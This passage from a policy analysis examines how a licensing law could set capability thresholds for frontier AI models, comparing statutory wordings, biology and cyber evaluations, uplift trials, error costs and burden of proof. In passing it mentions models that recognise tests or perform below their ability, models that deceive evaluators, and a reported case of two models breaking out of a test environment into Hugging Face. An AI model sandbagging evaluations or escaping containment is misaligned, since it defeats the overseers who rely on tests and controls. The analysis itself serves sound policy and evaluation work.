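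Any general threshold will cover some systems that nobody wants to license. To address this, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, included a fast-track exemption in its model licensing bill of April 2024. The developer of a narrow tool, such as a self-driving car or a fraud detector, could file a short form instead of going through the full process. With a list of exempt uses, developers of those tools can easily see that they qualify. The list would not help Firm A, whose harmless, general-purpose model has no single use to list on the form.

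California's legislators eventually removed the equivalence clause, after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and added a cost floor of $100 million. In the May version, the clause had extended coverage to some models below the compute threshold, whereas the floor in the final version exempted models above the threshold that cost $100 million or less to train. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed floor exempts larger and larger training runs. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost floor.

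### Able to help a person of a given skill

The most specific wordings come from developers' own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and describes capability thresholds as the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

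Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, specifies whom a model must be able to help. A model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers new weapons whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs would otherwise have to recruit.

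A developer could test for the lower threshold by recruiting people with science degrees, giving the model to half of them and comparing how the two groups do. But it would not know how large the difference must be, because the policy does not put a number on "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can manage with that uncertainty in a voluntary policy, where it judges its own compliance, but a licensing authority would have more trouble because it might have to defend its decision in court against a developer with its own experts.

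Some of the policy's thresholds depend on more than the model itself. One depends on how heavily an organization relies on its AI systems and what those systems can access. Another, for automated AI research, is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's example of doubled speed, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the pace, two years of progress fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

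An outsider could hardly check this without the company's internal records. Even so, Congress is considering a related measure. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

### Graded levels of hazard

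*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November and names no author, office or organization, proposes a common hazard scale for AI models. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set the levels and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. The proposal does not define the levels, so a developer would learn from it only that more dangerous models will need stronger protections.

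The scale would follow two existing ones, the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much of each radioactive material it holds, which its staff can measure. Biosafety levels require more judgment because they depend on how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. But a known microbe's properties are fairly stable, and a laboratory can look up the usual precautions for it. A new AI model has no such listing and no quantity comparable to the mass of plutonium, so the agencies would still have to choose tests or describe each level in words, as Anthropic does.

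Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. In 2023 it based its first policy on "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on biosafety levels. It now recommends that developers across the industry argue that their systems are safe, because it cannot specify the tests and safeguards far enough in advance. A government with access to classified information about weapons and to several companies' models might do better, but six months looks optimistic.

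Grades would be useful in a licensing law if someone could define them. For instance, a law could require notification at one grade and a license at the next, so that a developer whose model scored just below the licensing grade would still have some duties.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

A relative threshold compares a model with other models, while an absolute one sets a fixed level of ability. The two can cover different models. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen once it scores 60 on some test. Suppose also that five developers each release a model every year that scores ten points more than their last one. An absolute rule would cover every model that scores 60 or above, whereas a relative rule would cover every model within ten points of the best.

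| Year | The five scores | Covered by the absolute rule | Covered by the relative rule | Error of the relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 | 1 | 2 | Covers one harmless model |
| 2 | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 3 | 2 | Misses one dangerous model |
| 4 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 4 | 2 | Misses two dangerous models |

In the first year, a model scoring 60 needs a license under both rules. By the third year, the relative rule exempts a model with the same score, even though that model would help an amateur just as much. The absolute rule makes no errors here, but it covers one more developer every year.

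A relative threshold still has advantages. A regulator with few staff may want to watch the newest models, where unfamiliar dangers are likely to appear first. An old level of ability can also become less dangerous. For example, an attacker with last year's model may achieve less if better models have helped people patch their software. But the release of a better model doesn't show that anyone has patched the software. A relative threshold suits a law about dangers that nobody has identified yet, while an absolute one makes more sense for a known danger, such as help with making pathogens.

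A threshold that looks absolute can depend on what is already publicly available. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if that help is not publicly available. If one developer releases an open-weight model that can guide an amateur, the same guidance from later models is arguably already public and may no longer count, so a single release could raise the threshold for every developer. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons avoids this by comparing a model with a fixed baseline, a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. A statute could also name a baseline year.

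The table below compares the wordings, taking "training for the test" to include training a model to do badly.

| Wording | Precision | Fair notice | Resistance to training for the test | Aging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as the best models (EU) | Low | Poor, since a rival's release can change the answer | Fairly good for general benchmarks | Drops models that are still dangerous |
| Able to contribute to a named harm (Executive Order 14110) | Low | Clear about the harm, unclear about the amount | Good on paper, because no fixed test exists | Slow |
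| As good as a reference model (SB 1047, May 2024) | Medium | Fair once reference models exist | Fairly good for general benchmarks | Covers more developers each year |
| A stated score on a stated test | High | Very good | Poor | Fast |
| Able to help a person of stated skill (Anthropic) | Medium | Good about whom to test, poor about how much help counts | Depends on who runs the experiment | Slow if the baseline year is fixed |
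| Graded hazard levels (November 2026 proposal) | None yet | None until agencies publish the levels | Depends on the tests they choose | Depends on how often they revise the levels |

If a rule names a test and a pass mark, developers know almost exactly when they need a license, but they also know exactly what to train against. A broad description of harm lasts longer and is harder to game, but developers and officials can disagree in good faith about whether a model meets it. A law could combine the two by describing the harm in the statute and listing the tests separately, where they are easier to change.

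### Leaving the threshold to an agency

That someone would usually be a government agency. At the extreme, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), which concerns the Defense Department, defines a frontier model as one that the Secretary of Defense designates in consultation with other officials. A developer cannot work out its status from such a definition and has to wait for the Secretary to decide.

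Agencies have more technical expertise than legislatures and can change their rules faster. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a regulation is easier to challenge in court than a statute. A regulation also needs a statute to authorize it, and it can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override one. If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, an agency could not add a model trained with less compute just because it was dangerous.

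The US Supreme Court has recently given agencies less room to interpret statutes. Until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the separate major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides something of vast economic and political significance. Deciding which AI companies need a license could well qualify.

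If Congress required a license for "high-risk models" without defining the term, a court could reject the agency's capability threshold because it read the phrase differently, or because Congress had never clearly given the agency so large a decision. Congress can reduce this risk by expressly authorizing the agency to set the threshold, naming the harms it must consider, and stating how far it may move the threshold. *Loper Bright* leaves room for such grants of discretion. The same clauses can also restrict an agency. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

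In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, but the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block its amendments. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The Commission could probably add a biology benchmark to the evidence for high-impact capabilities. It would probably take a new law to define those capabilities by a fixed level of danger instead of by comparison with the most advanced models.

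Delegation is also slow. To issue a binding rule, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year. It can publish guidance much faster, but guidance cannot by itself oblige anyone to get a license. The six-month deadline in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* might therefore produce a useful reference scale well before an enforceable trigger. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

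An agency must also publish the threshold so that developers can comply with it. In August 2026, the White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That framework is voluntary, but a secret threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it without a license were an offense.

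An agency also may not know how to measure what Congress asks it to measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this objection to the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June, which relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

### Firm B under each wording

Suppose Firm B's adapted open-weight model can significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon, but is well behind the best models in general ability.

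The EU's definition probably does not cover Firm B's model, because the model does not match the most advanced models overall and the firm's own compute is too low for the presumption to apply. The Commission could try to designate the model under Annex XIII by pointing to its abilities in biology, but it would have to argue that strength in one field is equivalent to the broad capabilities of the most advanced models.

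Executive Order 14110's harm-based definition fits the model much better, provided that the model has tens of billions of parameters. A model with 8 billion would fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was. The order might also have covered the original open-weight model, since Firm B has shown that it can be modified to reach the dangerous level, but that depends on whether the modification was "easy". Firm B used 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly 700,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and costs about $2 million. That is easy for a company but difficult for a hobbyist.

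The order's interim compute test produces a different result. Firm B used far fewer than 10^26 operations but ten times the 10^23 threshold for biological sequence data. If its additional training used mainly such data, the test could cover Firm B based on that run alone. If officials also counted the original model's training, most of the data would be ordinary text and the lower threshold would not apply.

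Under SB 1047's equivalence clause, coverage would depend on the model's general performance. The adapted version might qualify if the open-weight model was already as good as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its skill in biology would make little difference. The final version of the bill would not have covered Firm B, because it covered an adapted model only if the adaptation used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, thirty times Firm B's total, and cost more than $10 million. Adding a named test with a pass mark would bring Firm B under the rule only if the test was about hazardous biology and Firm B's model passed it.

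In the example, Anthropic's lower threshold covers Firm B. But Anthropic also wants whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily. If size is measured by headcount, following that advice could exempt a 40-person firm with a dangerous model.

Firm B's model would presumably rank high for weapons of mass destruction on the November 2026 hazard scale, once the levels existed. But the proposal would place federal examiners only at companies "developing the most advanced AI models". Firm B is not one of them, so no examiner would be there to assign its model a level. Under the wordings that do cover Firm B, someone still has to measure how much the model helps a person with a science degree and estimate how far off that measurement might be.

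## How well can tests show which models are above the threshold?

Evaluators can't test Firm B's model directly by letting people try to build a weapon with its help, so they use safer tasks. They disagree about how much those tasks prove.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure for a finished model. Applied to biological weapons, it goes roughly like this:

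1. Evaluators work out how the harm could come about, for example by an untrained person growing a virus and releasing it.
2. They choose a task that can stand in for part of that path, such as answering questions about failed experiments or growing a harmless virus. They call this a proxy task.
3. They try to get the model to do the task, or to help people do it, as well as it possibly can. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra software tools or further training.
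4. They compare the score with a pass mark, and the developer or a regulator acts on the result.

Testing can go wrong at every step. Evaluators may overlook a route to the harm, or a model may fail the proxy task but still manage the real one another way. Evaluators may also stop testing a model that would have succeeded with better tools. They must also judge where to set the pass mark, and that choice can affect the result as much as the model's ability does.

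*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with little or no relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had an unnamed pre-release model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which the model had helped with.

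Under a rule fixed in advance, the uplift counted as "material" if at least one grade rose by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Yet in all four fields, experts rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better. If the rule had required only that the model could teach like an expert, all four fields would have crossed the threshold.

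A tenth of the scale is also a large rise to require when the event is rare. One grade was the estimated chance, from 0 to 100%, that an attack would cause mass casualties, so a tenth of the scale was 10 percentage points. One panel's average for biological plans written with the model's help was only 2.6%. Even if the model had raised the chance tenfold to reach that average, the rise would have been too small to count on that measure.

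### Question sets

Question sets are the easiest kind of evaluation to run, and even a firm with 40 staff could run one in a day or so. The best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. A typical question lists several statements, and the model must pick all the correct ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% with internet access on questions chosen for their own specialties.

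Most of the skills covered by the Virology Capabilities Test are useful for legitimate research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam answered only the text questions, because 172 of the 279 questions in the full set need images. Two developers can therefore both report a score on the test after answering quite different questions, so a law that named the test would also have to name the version.

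### Simulated attacks and expert probing

Tests of hacking ability can get much closer to the real harm, because testers can build a simulated network and let the model attack it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these networks cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

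AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range had taken five months to build. Britain's AI minister said officials had not expected a model to solve it until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

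This is strong evidence of hacking ability, but it doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI still calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before. Testing without safeguards makes sense for a capability trigger, which depends on what the model can do.

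The security company Irregular tests how well AI models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI model, and a licensing threshold set at "hard" might be easier to reach than one set at "medium".

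In expert probing, skilled people explore a model's abilities without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI relied partly on this method when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that it had seen some of the answers during training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra also did much better than its predecessor on the new test, and used two previously unknown flaws during it. Experts then had the model target a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

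Probing can uncover abilities that nobody thought to write a question about. Gupta and colleagues accept that it can prove a dangerous ability exists, but say that on its own it can't establish whether a model reliably helps a population of non-experts. Probing results would also be awkward evidence in a licensing dispute, since another team might probe the same model and reach a different conclusion.

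### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic published trial in biology, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the other half had only the internet.

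The trial mainly measured how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

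Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

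A regulator could reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not give many beginners the skills of a virologist in eight weeks, but it could not rule out that they gave some help. Anthropic's threshold leaves open whether a 1.4-fold increase counts as "significantly" helping someone.

### Why the written and laboratory results disagree

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* in the same month as Hong and colleagues' study and found something very different. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had taken.

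Participants in both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap. It is more likely to come from what people had to do. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for the assembly task, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice.

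Beginners may also be bad at getting help from a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, although people who used the model more did no better at growing cells. A trial with beginners could therefore understate what a practiced user would achieve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's threshold refers to roughly this group.

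The choice of test could determine whether a licensing rule covers a model. The mid-2025 models were probably above a threshold based on knowledge, but the best available trial failed to show that they were above one based on helping a beginner succeed at lab work. The second threshold is closer to the harm but takes far longer to apply. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and by December 2026 every model in the trial was old.

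| Study | Models tested | Some newer models by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 result | OpenAI's o3 and others | GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hong and colleagues | The same generation, plus GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview |
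| Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | None from OpenAI, and AISI has yet to run other companies' models |

No laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have covered the newer models. The written tests suggest that these models know more, but nobody has measured whether the extra knowledge closes the gap in laboratory work.

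### When a test becomes too easy

A test can only separate models if some of them fail it. Once the best models solve nearly everything, evaluators call the test saturated, and a high score shows that a model is above some level but not how far above. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, that several hacking tests were already saturated.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the same problem measuring how well models do software and research work. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks in November and found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are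 improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, March 2026). The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, which is 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a law had required a license for any model with a horizon above 10 hours, METR could not have told Anthropic with any confidence whether Opus 4.6 needed one.

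Choices in the analysis also affect the results. METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but the horizons of individual models varied much more. For instance, counting the people who had tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47%. Researchers can use such data to follow the trend, but a licensing authority needs to know whether a particular model is above the threshold.

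The tasks that matter most for AI research may be the hardest to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring such work means reading each design, which is slow, and the result depends on the reader.

METR also looked for AI's effect on research inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Newsroom America describes the finding as a possible doubling in the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling that automation plausibly explains, so even evaluators with unusually good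 access produced an uncertain estimate right at the threshold.

### What a failed test shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. For example, a model that breaks into a simulated network shows that it can do so, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't find the right way to bring it out.

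Tests can underestimate what a model is able to do. In one software security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of flaws known as buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator who cleared the model after the first test would have been wrong, and would have found out only because someone else tested it again. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability.

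A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is some evidence that it lacks the capability, and stronger evidence if the evaluators tried harder to elicit it. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle against amateurs, especially if the evaluators can use versions without safety training and train the model further on the dangerous task. That claim is much harder to justify for open-weight models, because attackers can do the same things and have years to do them. Tools also improve, so a model correctly judged to be below the threshold in January might be above it by December.

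When a model fails a test, a licensing authority should therefore consider how hard the evaluators tried to get it to succeed. The authority could require them to record which tools they gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and whether they had removed its safeguards. A low score from an afternoon of ordinary prompting should be treated as very weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

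A pass can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have partly reflected answers it had seen before, and o3's virology score was real but didn't carry over cleanly to the laboratory. A pass shows that the model can do the task in the test, but how close that task is to the harm has to be argued separately.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers have had to act before these questions were settled. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards of its third AI Safety Level as a precaution. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons, but it had not confirmed this either. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices had shown notable uplift, but add that some earlier uplift studies had only 8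 to 10 participants.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on its own computer. It treated the model as having "High" capability, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

The practice continued in 2026 with cyberattack capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out its highest level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI immediately tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.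 On 1 September, after 25 days of this extra protection, it announced that further tests had confirmed the Critical rating.

That is one good result for the "cannot rule it out" standard, but a legislature would need to tighten the standard before using it. Taken literally, it covers every model, even a homework helper, because no test can prove that a model lacks an ability such as making nerve gas. The companies applied it only when a model had already done well on preliminary tests and they were unsure how capable it was. A statute could do the same by first requiring some positive sign, such as an expert-level score on a question set or a successful attack on a cyber range.

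OpenAI could also loosen its precautions without anyone's agreement if later tests indicated that its model was below the threshold. But if a state licensing authority required a developer to hold a license because it suspected that a model was above the threshold, the developer would want a right to have that decision reviewed.

### What the errors cost

Suppose an authority tests 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Its test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones.

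| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 4 | about 5 (95 × 0.05 = 4.75) | about 9 |
| Test clears the model | 1 | about 90 | about 91 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The authority finds four of the five dangerous models. It also flags about five harmless ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged models are harmless, even though the test correctly clears 95% of harmless models. This happens because harmless models are so much more common. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, about six in every seven flagged models would be harmless.

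Those numbers would be hard to defend under a ban, because five developers would each lose a harmless product to a faulty test. If they needed a license instead, they would have to apply, secure their models, submit to inspections and probably wait, but they could stay in business. They could also ask for another test, and the authority would have good reason to review their cases.

Missing a model that is above the threshold is worse than a false alarm, because the developer stays unsupervised and has no duty to guard the model against theft or report incidents. The licensing authority may discover the mistake only when someone uses the model to do harm. If the model's weights are already public, the developer can't recall them. This is a good reason for the authority to accept more false alarms than it would under a ban.

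The number of extra harmless models worth flagging to catch one more dangerous model depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that a lower pass mark would raise the share of dangerous models flagged from 80% to 95% and the share of harmless ones flagged from 5% to 20%. For every 100 models tested, the authority would on average flag an extra 0.75 dangerous models and 14.25 harmless ones. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as requiring a license for a harmless one (14.25 / 0.75 = 19). That is easy to believe of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it may not be true of one that could help with an expensive but ordinary cyberattack.

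False alarms do more harm when a license is harder to get. If the authority takes two years to decide, or often refuses, a license requirement is close to a ban for a small firm.

The authority could also test the 91 cleared models a second time. If the new test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would have an 80% chance of finding the dangerous model that the first test missed, and would raise four or five more false alarms. But the mistakes would probably be related, because if the first team got a low score for lack of a good tool, a second team without that tool would get a low score too. A different kind of evaluation, such as expert probing after a question set, would be more useful than repeating the first.

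All these figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. Doctors can check a screening test against what later happens to the patients, but no one can check an evaluation against a list of AI models known to be dangerous or harmless. No such list exists, and for weapons of mass destruction one hopes it never will. The best substitute is probably a trial like Active Site's, which had too few successes to be conclusive even about the models it tested.

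### Who should have to prove it

If tests are often inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the authority had to prove that a model was above the threshold before requiring a license, for biology it would need something like a large laboratory trial with a clear result. Under that rule, developers of the models of mid-2025 would almost certainly not have needed a license. In court, the authority might also have to show that its finding was more likely than not to be right. A flag in the example above wouldn't meet that standard, because only about 46% of the flagged models are dangerous. But if the authority ignored every flag for that reason, it would leave all five dangerous models unlicensed.

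Barnett and Thiergart want each developer to publish the assumptions behind its evaluations, for example that the proxy tasks are good and that elicitation was thorough, and to justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they want development to stop. They also think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule, applied strictly, would halt much of frontier AI development. Requiring a developer that couldn't justify its assumptions to get a license instead would be a much milder consequence.

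There are good reasons to ask more of the developer. It has the trained model, including versions without safety training, and it knows what was in the training data. It can also work on elicitation for longer than an outside team with a few weeks of access. But if developers have to prove that their models are harmless, and hardly any can, then who needs a license depends on who has to offer proof, rather than on capability. A legislature would have to settle that by compute, size or something else that is easy to check.

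A more workable arrangement would shift the burden of proof to the developer once the authority had shown a warning sign, such as an expert-level score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The law would then presume that the model was above the threshold unless the developer showed otherwise. The statute could require the authority to show only reasonable grounds for suspicion, so that a court would not demand a level of proof that no test can supply. The developer could answer with a better trial or with evidence that the score was misleading, and it would have to show how hard it had tried to bring out the dangerous ability.

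Under this arrangement, Firm A, whose model is weak at hazardous tasks, should get a low score and have nothing to disprove, as long as someone has tested the model properly. Firm B's model would score high on virology, and the firm would have to rebut that score. It could hardly afford an eight-week trial with 153 people, so it would probably accept the license, which is the right outcome in its case. A firm of the same size with a harmless assistant for vaccine researchers might get the same virology score, and it couldn't afford the trial either.

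## How can a developer be covered before its model has been tested?

An authority can shift the burden of proof after a high virology score only if the model already exists. A capability trigger is therefore circular, because the test result determines who needs a license but is available only after the developer has built the model. By then, a thief may have copied the model, the developer's staff may be using it, or it may be on sale.

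The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry association, notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires a wide release, so developers can test for it shortly beforehand. A model that acts on its own, deceives its evaluators or is valuable enough for a foreign government to steal can be dangerous much earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

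### When a duty could begin

Suppose Firm C approves its plan 60 days before training starts. The main run uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 120 days, or 3 × 10^26 in total. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 on about day 4 and the American threshold of 10^26 on about day 40. Post-training takes another 30 days. A licensing law could impose its first duty at any of six moments.

| Moment | Firm C's calendar | What anyone can know about the model |
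|---|---|---|
| Plan | 60 days before the start | Compute budget, data and design |
| Start of training | Day 1 | The same, plus results from smaller trial runs |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Days 30, 60 and 90 | Scores of a partly trained model |
| End of the main run | Day 120 | Scores of a model without post-training |
| Internal use | Day 150 | Full test results, if evaluators have had time |
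| Release | Day 180 | Full test results and reports from early users |

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days and that deeper tests of a model near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks. If evaluators receive the finished model on day 150 and need two weeks to test it, Firm C's staff will have used it for that long before anyone knows whether the firm needs a license. A trial like Active Site's, with eight weeks of laboratory sessions, would end on day 206, almost a month after release. A law could forbid all use until the tests are complete, but this would not protect the model from theft during training.

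### Presuming capability from planned compute

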